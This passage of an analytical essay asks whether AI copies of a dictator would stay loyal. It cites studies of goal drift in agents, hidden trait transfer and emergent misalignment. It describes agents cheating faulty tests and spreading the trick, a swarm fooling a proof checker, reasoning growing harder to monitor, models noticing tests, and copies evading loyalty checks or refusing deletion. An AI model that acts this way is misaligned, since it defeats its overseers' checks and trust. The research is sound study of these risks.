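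The regime could also test a copy's loyalty, for example by staging a fake coup and seeing which side the copy took. Testers at least as capable as the copy should notice any clue that would give the test away. If the regime wanted smarter minds, it could improve them in small steps and have several older minds check each decision a new one made, with more computing time than the new one had.

Still, a disloyal copy could wait for a signal that no tester could fake. For example, it could behave perfectly until someone showed it the factors of a very large number, which are extremely hard to find but easy to check. Long experience would also be hard to fake, since simulating 30 years in office for one test could take about as much computing as running an official for 30 years. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise a copy whenever it met something the testers could not have produced, and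 would use transparency tools to look for any plan to wait for such a signal.

Testing for dangerous ideas also exposes the testers to them. A few unaffected testers might be enough to raise the alarm, and the regime could then reset everyone involved. But if all the testers had come to accept the idea, they would report that nothing was wrong with the copy.

### Whether reflection would lead to the same values

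These methods can treat a lasting disagreement with the original as a fault, even when it comes from careful thought. Finnveden and colleagues consider it possible that careful thought leads minds with very different starting values to similar conclusions, and they mention moral realism as one possible reason. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, a Stalin and a Gandhi who both inquired for long enough might discover them.

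They would also have to care about what they found. An agent of the kind Everitt and colleagues describe could learn that cruelty is wrong and still keep its old goal, because adopting a new one would score badly by the old one. A human emulation seems more likely to change, since people sometimes change their values in response to arguments. A principal who feared convergence would therefore have a reason to prefer designed agents to copies of himself.

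Another possible route is Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds. A large enough universe might contain many distant agents who reason much as we do. If choosing to respect their values is evidence that they will respect ours, each side has a reason to give some weight to the other's values. Agents who accepted this would act more alike even if their values still differed.

Finnveden and colleagues concede that if all philosophically ambitious institutions converged, such institutions could not stabilise many different sets of values. Only institutions that refused to investigate some philosophical questions could do that. A principal with unusual goals would then have to choose between letting his copies think freely and keeping those goals.

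The regime's own court might provide some evidence. If 11 copies of Stalin heard the arguments in different orders and all arrived at the same new view, the order could not explain the change. But copies of one mind share its blind spots, so their agreement would be little evidence of whether someone like Gandhi would reach the same view. A better experiment would need minds that started with very different values, and a regime of loyal copies might not keep any such minds.

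### The price of forbidding reflection

A regime that feared where reflection might lead could forbid it. If an argument kept changing its copies' minds, the regime could build simple AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from everyone else. When a decision depended on the argument, the regime could choose a safe but suboptimal option. It could also stop all philosophical inquiry, or halt technology and social change so that no official ever faced a dilemma it had not already considered. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even incoherent values can last if nobody is allowed to examine them.

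They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to, but this estimate assumes the institution could use these bans. A regime that allowed open inquiry would have to rely on its judges, supervisors and tests, which are least effective against an argument that persuades every copy. The estimate is therefore more convincing for a regime that restricts inquiry than for one that allows it.

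The bans would have drawbacks even for a ruler who cared only about his own goals. At least one copy would have to encounter each new argument before the regime could filter out that specific argument. Useful research also raises unsettling questions. Engineers who study why digital labourers break down under stress might find evidence that they suffer, which bears directly on the petition to count as workers. Banning the research would make the regime's judges less likely to change their minds, but the regime would understand its workforce less well.

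The principal might also have wanted to hear some of the arguments. Finnveden and colleagues warn that their methods can suppress both accidental drift, which most institutions would want to prevent, and changes that come from learning and reflection, which they hope many would want to allow. Suppose Stalin's real aim was a powerful state, and he thought a certain economic plan would achieve it. If the regime bans all criticism of the plan, his copies will stay loyal to the plan even if it weakens the state.

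## What experiments on language-model agents show about lasting goals

Nobody can test a loyal copy yet. The nearest evidence comes from language-model agents, which use tools to carry out a task in many steps. Developers can already copy and reset these agents exactly. An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, but its context (the text it is working on) keeps growing and can change what it does. Further training changes the weights. A regime would have to worry that a copy might change through its context whenever it stayed in one job for long, and through training whenever it was prepared for new work.

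### Whether agents keep a goal through a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent had written instructions to pursue one goal, such as low emissions, while emails and news articles pushed it towards another, such as profit. The drift score was the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal without this pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. An agent that put 80 percent of its money into low-emission companies without pressure and 60 percent under pressure would score 0.2.

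The study tested four models, all now old, and each drifted to some extent. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, and fell sharply when the instructions told the agents to pursue profit alone and ignore emissions.

In a harder test, the agent had to seek profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions, then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still switched back after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and its new investments never showed drift in 240 runs. It lapsed only by failing to sell some of what it had bought earlier. The other models also drifted more by inaction than by action. Suppose a regime told a copy of Stalin to allow private trade for five years, as a step towards a planned economy. If the copy drifted in the same way,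 it would stop licensing new shops after the five years but leave the old ones open.

Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most agents drifted much less. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of those replies. They infer that agents tend to repeat patterns of behaviour in their context, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. If they are right, an official's goals would be more likely to drift over ten years of compromises than over ten uneventful years.

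Newer models resist pressure much better, but they can inherit drift from another agent. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift in any of the newer models they ran through 30 steps of the same simulation. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on as GPT-4o mini had. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. The effect depends heavily on the task, since most models recovered well from the same kind of handover in a simulated emergency room, where agents decided the order of patients.

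Resetting an agent may not remove its drift. A fresh copy would have the original weights, but it would have to read its predecessor's files to learn the job, and could pick up the drift from them.

A long record can also make a goal too hard to change. Menon and colleagues let each agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its instructions to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A principal who found a mistake in his copies' instructions might have to wipe their context as well as correct the mistake.

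### When instructions conflict with trained values

The goals in these experiments were written instructions, which can conflict with values a model acquired in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row under a fixed rule. In one version, the rule put speed ahead of security, and the code contained comments in favour of security. GPT-5 mini never broke the rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in all ten runs. When the rule put security first and the comments were in favour of speed, the model showed little drift.

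Across three models and three pairs of values, agents were generally more likely to abandon a rule that opposed security or privacy than one that supported them. Grok Code Fast 1, however, drifted away from privacy under pressure. The programs were small, and Saebo and colleagues admit that the rules were somewhat contrived.

A principal might not welcome an agent that slowly stops following an order, though most people would if the order were to be careless with passwords. If he built his officials from a commercial model and gave them his goals as written orders, they might gradually return to the values of the company that trained it. Training his goals into the weights would work better, though the goals would still not be safe from every kind of pressure, as the Grok result shows.

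Longer tests have produced sudden breakdowns as well as gradual drift. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test called Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. The breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the context was. A regime could cope with such failures because an official in a meltdown is easy to spot and reset.

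The survey also warns that when agents on long tasks have to compress their context to make room, they can lose parts of it without anyone noticing, and their goals can drift as a result. A regime could guard against this by regularly reloading the original instructions from an error-corrected file.

### What training passes on

If a regime trained its next template on records of its officials' work, it might pass on their traits as well as their skills. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it produce only sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers. According to Particle.news, in *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, the students named owls as their favourite animal over 60 percent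 of the time, against about 12 percent for a comparison model. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning and found that it could also transmit broadly misaligned behaviour.

Suppose the copy of Stalin who came to pity his province also kept its grain accounts. The accounts are accurate and never mention pity, so a censor would find nothing to remove, but a template trained on them might still be slightly more lenient. This is speculative, because most of the experiments used very simple traits. In its press release on the study, Nature Asia notes that researchers still need to find out how more complex traits might pass between models.

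Loyal copies would be especially exposed to this effect if it depends on how similar the teacher and student models are. In *Subliminal Learning*, a summary of their own work, Cloud and colleagues report that the effect occurs only when both models were fine-tuned from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that the two must start from the same weights, because otherwise the student would not link the pattern in the numbers to the same trait.

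Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary but helps a great deal. Using very small models, they measured how much more likely each student was to name the teacher's favourite animal than control students who had learned from an unbiased teacher.

| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students that beat every control | Typical rise in those students |
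|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched the originals only in how often each number appeared. The Pythia models still showed 40 to 92 percent of the effect, so shuffling the numbers in the grain accounts might not make them safe.

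The effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. When they trained all the weights of a Qwen model with about 7 billion weights, the effect vanished. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student named wolves 50 percent of the time when tested with the opening instructions used in its training, but only 13 percent without them. The untrained model named wolves 9 percent of the time.

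Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights, but in a model about 40 times smaller, so both results could be correct. A regime could reduce the risk by training its templates only on carefully checked records from recently reset copies, but it would lose some of what experienced copies had learned. It could also try to use the effect to pass on loyalty, but the effect is imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes students that picked up both the teacher's trait and related ones.

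Training a model on one kind of harmful material can change its behavior well beyond that material. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that this could make a model broadly misaligned in its answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. The model could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so a tester who only made such requests might miss the change. Later researchers produced the same effect, called emergent misalignment, in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Training a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, was enough to produce it.

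Finnveden and colleagues proposed teaching a trusted mind a new skill by changing it as little as possible. These results suggest that even a small change to the weights can greatly change behavior. But the training material in the experiments was harmful, and lessons in reactor physics might not have this effect. The regime would have more reason to worry about its secret police, because a copy trained to forge confessions might also become less honest with its superiors.

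The regime might at least learn which answers to check. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from harmful training varied greatly from one question to another. They used the model's internal activity before this training to partly predict which answers would get worse.

### How cheating spreads among copies

A regime of copies would rely on them to watch one another, so it matters whether one copy's misconduct makes others misbehave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. About four-fifths of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

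Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get round the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

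Cheating could also start without a bad example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and did not read it. One careless line in a regime's regulations could similarly cause a common-mode failure by misleading every copy at once.

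Catching cheats did not reliably deter other agents from cheating. Vaid had another copy of gpt-5.6-luna review the submissions, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The record marked nearly all the cheats as rejected, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then read it cheated too. A regime could benefit from the fact that a copy can be a strict inspector even when other copies are cheating, but a public trial would also show every other official how the offence worked.

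Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record had not marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 percent if it had. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, cheating reached 30 percent after three rounds if the honest agents stayed silent and 12 percent if they posted warnings.

Google DeepMind researchers saw something similar in a swarm of AI agents working on mathematical proofs. According to tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly before one of them found a way to fool the automatic checker. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the checker had accepted fake proofs for the remaining 34 problems. About 24 percent of the agents audited the fakes, complained or warned others, but they had no power to stop the cheating. A regime would need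 to give its inspectors that power, which would make a disloyal inspector more dangerous.

Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents shared exploits on a message board. The agents who found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the case may show cheaters finding one another as much as honest agents starting to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because he decided which agents would see a cheat.

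### What contagion does to a vote

The court of restarted minds was reliable only if its judges erred independently. Suppose instead that 11 judges rule one after another, and each treats the earlier rulings as accepted precedent. Using Vaid's figures, each judge has a 4 percent chance of ruling wrongly if all the earlier rulings were sound, and a 94 percent chance if any of them was wrong. The majority then rules wrongly about 21 percent of the time. If the judges voted without seeing one another's rulings, the majority would be wrong in fewer than two cases in a million.

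Adding judges would make the court err more often. With 21 judges, the majority would be wrong about 34 percent of the time, because there are more chances for an early mistake that the rest follow. Cheating on a programming test is very different from judging a petition, so the real error rates could be much lower. But secret ballots would be an easy precaution, and the regime should probably not let judges read recent precedents before they vote.

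Uniformity makes the choice of template much more important. A team that mixed several models would probably include some that resisted any given temptation, but in a government of copies, either nearly all officials would resist or nearly all would give in. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and when shown a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The principal would choose a template that passed his tests, but it might still fail in other situations. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

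Resets limited the spread of cheating in these experiments. When an agent that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, it cheated 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents whose first problem had also come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the gap nearly disappeared, at 39 percent against 32. Menon and colleagues instead gave the new model the whole record of its predecessor's work, and drift often persisted after the handover. A regime might therefore limit contagion by keeping handover notes short, but the new official would then lack some of the experience that made the old one useful.

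### How well anyone could check loyalty today

An inspector could read what a copy writes as it reasons, or look at the activity inside its network. Reading the reasoning is easier but is becoming less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in office.

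Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of a model, once hoped to explain fully how it works. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has now largely turned to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, and Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

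Today's tools mostly detect particular concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its processing. Vaid trained a detector on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to recognise the model's internal activity when someone tells it that cheating is allowed. Agents that saw a cheat accepted scored 0.49 on a scale where 0 is an agent working alone and 1 is an agent with explicit permission. A regime could use a detector like this to notice that an official had begun to treat bribery as normal, but only if it had trained one for bribery.

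It could also compare an official with the saved state. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* mentions research showing that narrow training leaves readable traces in a model's internal activity. This finding is encouraging for MacAskill's periodic checks against the original, but a change of loyalty would be much harder to spot in a copy who had run a port for five years. No current tool can identify all of a model's goals and confirm that they match its principal's.

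### From one task to a thousand years

Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 240 runs without making new investments against its goal, which is good evidence that a goal can survive a long task. But the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.25 percent per run, the usual 95 percent upper limit after 240 independent attempts without a failure. At that rate, an official who did 100 such tasks a year without a reset would have a 72 percent chance of drifting within the first year. Showing that this first-year chance was below 1 percent would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the result would cover only one year of one kind of work.

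More testing could settle questions about a year in office, but not about centuries, over which officials would meet situations that no tester had imagined. These experiments also provide little evidence about emulations, which would learn the way a human brain does.

These experiments may also make lasting goals look harder to achieve than they are. Companies train these models to be useful to millions of customers and to adapt to their context, whereas a regime could train its officials for years solely to keep one goal. Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-5.6-luna behaved very differently after seeing the same cheat accepted, so a model's design and training probably matter a great deal. But the agents in a gpt-5.6-luna team all had the same weights, and whether one of them cheated still depended largely on what it had just read. A principal who gave every official the same mind might therefore still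 have to control what each of them saw.

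## Whether copies of one person would stay loyal to that person

Two exact copies of a selfish ruler would agree about almost everything, but each would want to be the one who rules. Finnveden and colleagues warn about this conflict over agent-relative goals. It could arise without any copying error or value drift, because the copies would have exactly the original's ambition.

### Three claimants to one throne

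Suppose Stalin survives a brain scan and starts two copies of himself. Each of the three wants as much power as possible for himself, and any two can overpower the third. If the original keeps all the power, the copies can depose him and take half each. He can then offer one of them 60 percent to change sides and keep 40 percent for himself, which leaves both better off. The excluded copy can make one of them a better offer. The bargaining never settles, because under any division at least one pair holds less than all the power and can gain by joining against the third.

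Now suppose Stalin wants only a planned economy and doesn't care who runs it. All three then rank every outcome in the same order, and none of them wants a coup, because it would disrupt the plan. They might still disagree about facts. A copy who had spent five years in the planning office might think he would run the economy much better than the original. But if he could prove it, the original would want him to take over.

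Most people have both kinds of goal. Suppose a copy gives weight w to sitting on the throne himself and 1 − w to the success of the plan, with each measured from 0 to 1. A coup would succeed with probability p, and the attempt would set the plan back by c either way. Ignoring punishment, the copy gains from trying if

wp > (1 − w)c, which means w > c/(p + c).

If the coup has an even chance of success and would reduce the plan's value by 0.05, a copy would rebel if w were only a little over 9 percent. Even a copy who cared nine times as much about the plan as about his own position would therefore rebel. Fear of punishment would deter some copies, but the officials punishing them would be copies with the same temptation to rebel.

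The principal might try to avoid this by making copies who want Stalin to rule, whether or not they are Stalin. But every copy remembers being born in Gori and may believe that he is Stalin. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines that someone has uploaded Dave without destroying his brain, leaving a BioDave and a DigiDave. Chalmers finds it natural to say that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends and that DigiDave has no right to them. Stalin's copies might likewise accept that they have no right to his power, but they would remember holding it themselves.

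### Whether a copy would give way

Parfit's view that psychological continuity is what matters in survival might lead a copy to accept deletion, as Shulman thought, but it would not give the copy a reason to obey the original. Chalmers discusses a case in which Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, and notes that it raises uncomfortable questions about whether they have the same rights. If continuity is what matters, a copy made yesterday has about as much continuity with the earlier person as the original does, and about as good a claim to the original's position.

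A rival theory holds that a person survives as whoever continues him most closely. That would be the original for as long as he lived. After his death, thousands of copies might be tied as the closest.

Perhaps few people hold any such view firmly enough to act on it. According to Chalmers, 34 percent of philosophers in the 2009 survey favoured a psychological account of personal identity. Of these, 22 percent still thought a person would die if a machine destroyed their body and built an exact copy elsewhere. Chalmers himself leans towards the psychological account, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo an upload that destroyed his brain.

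In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43 percent of respondents claimed to care as much about who they would be 200 years after such an upload as about themselves today. People who answer a cryonics survey are not very typical. The survey's author also wonders whether those who made this claim would accept a 1 percent risk of dying now as readily as they would accept the same risk for the future upload.

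The other reason Shulman gives for accepting deletion is devotion to a cause. His examples include a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results and might agree to be replaced by a copy who would do more good. But a general in the middle of a war might believe that a fresh copy, who knew nothing about the front, would lose the war. His devotion to the cause, which once led him to accept deletion, would then give him a reason to refuse it.

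In Shulman's scenario, members of the group consent in advance to being deleted after a limited time, before their values can diverge. A copy whose values have not changed will probably comply when the time comes, but the regime has little need to delete him. One whose values have changed may no longer care about his promise, so the regime would need to be able to switch off copies who objected.

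Shulman also considers a person, A, who cares only about her own future selves. If she is about to become two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both, she should want each copy to care about the other as much as about itself. Suppose B could give up one hour of computing time to save C three. A selfish B would refuse, but A would want B to agree, because the copies would gain two hours overall. She therefore has a reason to train or alter her successors to care about each other.

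This works for someone who divides and disappears, but less well for a ruler who stays. Stalin does not care equally about himself and his copies. He would want B and C to be devoted to him and not to each other, since two copies who trusted each other completely would be well placed to depose him. Ordinary experience might also weaken the copies' devotion, because a copy who makes a sacrifice remembers the loss while someone else experiences the benefit.

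If one person in a million would reliably put their copies ahead of themselves, an operator who could scan anyone would have about 8,000 candidates. But a principal who wants to copy himself has only one candidate, and he may be unsuitable. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that people likely to become global dictators are more likely than others to be narcissistic, Machiavellian, sadistic or psychopathic. Copies with these traits would be poorly suited to a government whose members have to defer to one another.

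The principal might do better to copy a devoted follower instead. Ten thousand copies of a bodyguard who wants Stalin to rule would all want the same ruler. They could still compete to be Stalin's favourite, and they would not have his judgement.

### How copies might get on in office

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, calls all the copies of one human a clan and predicts that its members would trust one another more than families or identical twins do today. A clan could act as a unit in finance, politics and legal liability, but to stay united it would have to keep its members from arguing or competing. That would be difficult in a government of copies, whose ministers would meet with one another and compete for the same budget.

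Hanson also expects most emulations to identify strongly with a particular job and team, and newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly. A copy of Stalin who ran the navy might soon adopt the navy's goals. These forecasts are for a competitive economy, which would favour personalities that were good at governing copies of themselves. Stalin would not have been selected for this ability, because he rose to power by governing other people.

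Hanson thinks emulations would see the end of a copy made for a short task as a kind of forgetting rather than a death. Most of these copies would last a day or less, so they would have little to lose. A minister who had served for 30 years would have much more to lose, and the regime might offer him retirement at a slower speed. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so at a thousandth of human speed he would cost about a thousandth as much as at full human speed and experience one year per millennium.

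An emulated principal would also have to retire once a few centuries of experience had made his mind too inflexible. If he then handed over to a younger saved state of himself, his successor would remember none of those centuries and might disagree with much of what he had done.

### Emulations, imitations and designed agents

An emulation would inherit the principal's ambition. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that engineers might modify emulations to serve the main goal more wholeheartedly, or that strong institutions might compensate for the emulations' selfishness. It could be hard to remove the ambition from an emulation of Stalin without changing his political judgement, much of which consisted of identifying rivals for power.

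If the principal purged his rivals, a model trained to imitate him well might well purge its own, including other imitations of him. Such a model might seem safer because it need not have goals of its own, but it could still reproduce his behavior.

A designed agent could lack the desires for survival and status that Finnveden and colleagues think most humans will always have. Every copy could have the same goal, such as doing what the principal wants. An agent that wanted to survive only to serve the principal would not mind another copy serving in its place. This is the best way to prevent copies from competing for the throne, but it makes the regime depend entirely on the agents' alignment.

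### How well imitations match real people

An imitation must also decide as the principal would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,052 American adults. Each person talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours, answered surveys and played games for real money, then repeated the surveys and games two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 imitated each person without seeing their answers to the questions it had to predict.

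| Source of the predictions | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Claude, given only demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 0.24 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

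Given the interviews and other answers, Claude matched people's survey answers about 92 percent as well as people matched their own. *Synthetic Personalities* gives 86 percent for an earlier version of the study. This way of scoring is generous, since giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75 percent. The interviews and other answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between that score and people's own consistency.

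In games such as dividing money or deciding whether to trust another player, knowing more about a person did not help the models predict that person's choices. Claude's choices were closer to the ones that earn the most money than people's real choices were. The smaller model had a lower error, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. Much of a ruler's work involves decisions with those stakes.

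Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested how well a model predicted the differences between each person's answers and the average human answer to each question. When people answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61 percent of the variation in these differences was stable. Most of this stable part was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less. The model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answers recovered 58 percent.

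Ahn and colleagues used older models than Claude Opus 5.5, which may explain some of the difference from Park's results. Accuracy also depended on the type of question. The model recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part when predicting whether participants supported various policies, but less than 1 percent on other questions. An imitation of Stalin might therefore match his views on land reform fairly well but be much worse at choosing the people he would promote.

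More data may not solve this. In Ahn's study, fine-tuning models on human answers made them worse at predicting what was particular to each person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* found that giving models more of a person's writing did not reliably reduce their errors. The models it tested are all old now, but they also did worse on people who scored very high or very low on a personality trait. This could matter for copies of dictators, who probably have unusual personalities.

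The hardest cases would be ones the principal had never considered. Marchegiani's *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) criticises a proposal to train models on patients' digital records to predict which treatments the patients would want. She argues that doctors can read any relevant evidence in the record directly. Without such evidence, the model can at best rely on what people in general tend to prefer, but its answer will still sound like the patient.

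This dilemma leaves out the cases in between. Park and colleagues found that the interviews explicitly contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and evidence for inferring the answer to about four in ten. But such evidence would become scarcer as the world changed.

Resets might also make copies behave less like the principal. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) conjectures that an agent that knows someone can undo its mistakes will not keep showing the caution and commitment of a person who has to live with them. Brunet proposes an experiment to test this, and knew of no study in which people had interacted with an AI copy of someone for weeks or months to see when its behavior revealed that it was a copy.

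### Whose values the copies would serve

Hospitals face a small version of this problem when a patient can no longer decide. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* explains that a surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, but surrogates often guess wrong. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes this as a counterfactual question about what the patient would decide in the present circumstances. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30 percent of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A model might therefore predict what a patient now wants for a future illness but be wrong about what the patient will want once ill.

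Suppose Stalin fills his government with loyal copies of himself in 1953 and stays alive. In 1973 he decides that collective farms were a mistake and orders his ministers to give the land back to the peasants.

If the ministers serve his values as they were on the day of copying, they may refuse, because by the standards of 1953 he has drifted. They might even depose him and believe they were being loyal.

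Ministers who serve his current wishes would hand over the land. His rule would be secure, but his values would not be locked in, because the ministers would pursue whatever he came to want. If he decided to give up power, they would let him.

If the ministers followed a written goal, the outcome would depend on its wording. "Keep all farmland collective" would rule out the reform. "Make the country strong" would leave the ministers to work out whether private farms would help. Stalin could reserve the right to amend the text, but the ministers would in practice be following his current wishes again.

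None of these arrangements would reliably produce what Brunet considers the best possible copy, one that changes as the original would have changed. By that standard, a copy of Stalin from 1953 who also came to doubt the collective farms might be more faithful to him than one who never did. A regime that wanted to keep his values unchanged would try to prevent such doubts, even if Stalin himself would have developed them.

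If Stalin died, ministers who served a written goal or his 1953 values could carry on. Those who served his living wishes would have nobody to obey unless he had left instructions. He could have told them to restart a saved version of him, but he would have had to say which one. The 1953 version would restore the collective farms, while the 1973 version would break them up again. Ministers might favour whichever version shared their views.

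The principal would cause more trouble by editing his own mind. MacAskill thinks an extremist might permanently fix his own preferences to prove his devotion to a party, and ordinary people might do the same under social pressure. Suppose that in 1983 Stalin makes himself unable to doubt anything in the party newspaper. Ministers who follow his current wishes would, in effect, take orders from the newspaper's editor. If Stalin were an emulation by then, an intruder could make a similar change without his consent and take over the whole state by altering one mind.

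Ministers who remembered the old Stalin might refuse to obey the new one. Brunet cites five experiments in which people judged moral traits to be more essential to identity than memory. In another study of 248 people caring for patients with neurodegenerative disease, patients seemed more like a different person after losing their moral faculty than after losing their memory. If emulated ministers judged the same way, they would more readily accept a Stalin who had forgotten the war than one with new values.

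The principal could require that a copy saved before each edit approve the change. This would prevent many hijackings, but it would also let his past self veto his present self's decisions. A ruler who mainly wanted to stay in charge would probably choose copies that followed his current wishes instead, because copies loyal to anything else might turn on him. A ruler who cared more about the planned economy than about himself would have a better reason to take that risk. Rulers who care least about ruling in person may therefore be the most likely to lock in their values permanently.

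## What has ended past regimes, and whether loyal copies would prevent it

Even if Stalin's copies kept his values and never fought each other for power, somebody else could still overthrow them. War, resistance and failed succession plans have typically brought down totalitarian states, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. New technology and ideas have also changed what governments wanted, sometimes without bringing them down. Loyal copies would free a ruler from depending on heirs and soldiers, but they would do little against a rival with loyal copies of his own.

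### What happens when a dictator dies

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. In extracts from an essay posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Caplan concludes that the most dangerous technology would be one that helps such a regime solve the problem of succession. According to 80,000 Hours, he has estimated an 80 percent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had not aged.

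Anders Sandberg, who also worked on the mathematics of backup copies, disagrees. He used databases of political leaders to estimate how a ruler's risk of losing power changes with age, then removed the effect of ageing. He told 80,000 Hours that dictators who never aged would rule only about four years longer than the present average of around 12. New dictators face a high risk because they have many enemies. The risk falls as they get rid of their rivals, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. But most dictators lose power to the people around them, and one who never aged would still face that threat.

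If ageless dictators averaged 16 years in power and faced the same risk every year, only about 2 percent would last another 65 years, roughly the time between Stalin's death and when Sandberg and Caplan gave their views. That is far below 80 percent, but Stalin was not an average dictator. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied how authoritarian leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years left power after the Cold War. Most commonly they died in office (31 percent), followed by removal in revolts (24 percent) and coups (10 percent). Among those who were at least 65 and had concentrated power in their own hands, half died in office. Soviet history fits this pattern. Insiders removed Malenkov after about two years and Khrushchev after nine, while Stalin and Brezhnev died in office after 26 and 18 years.

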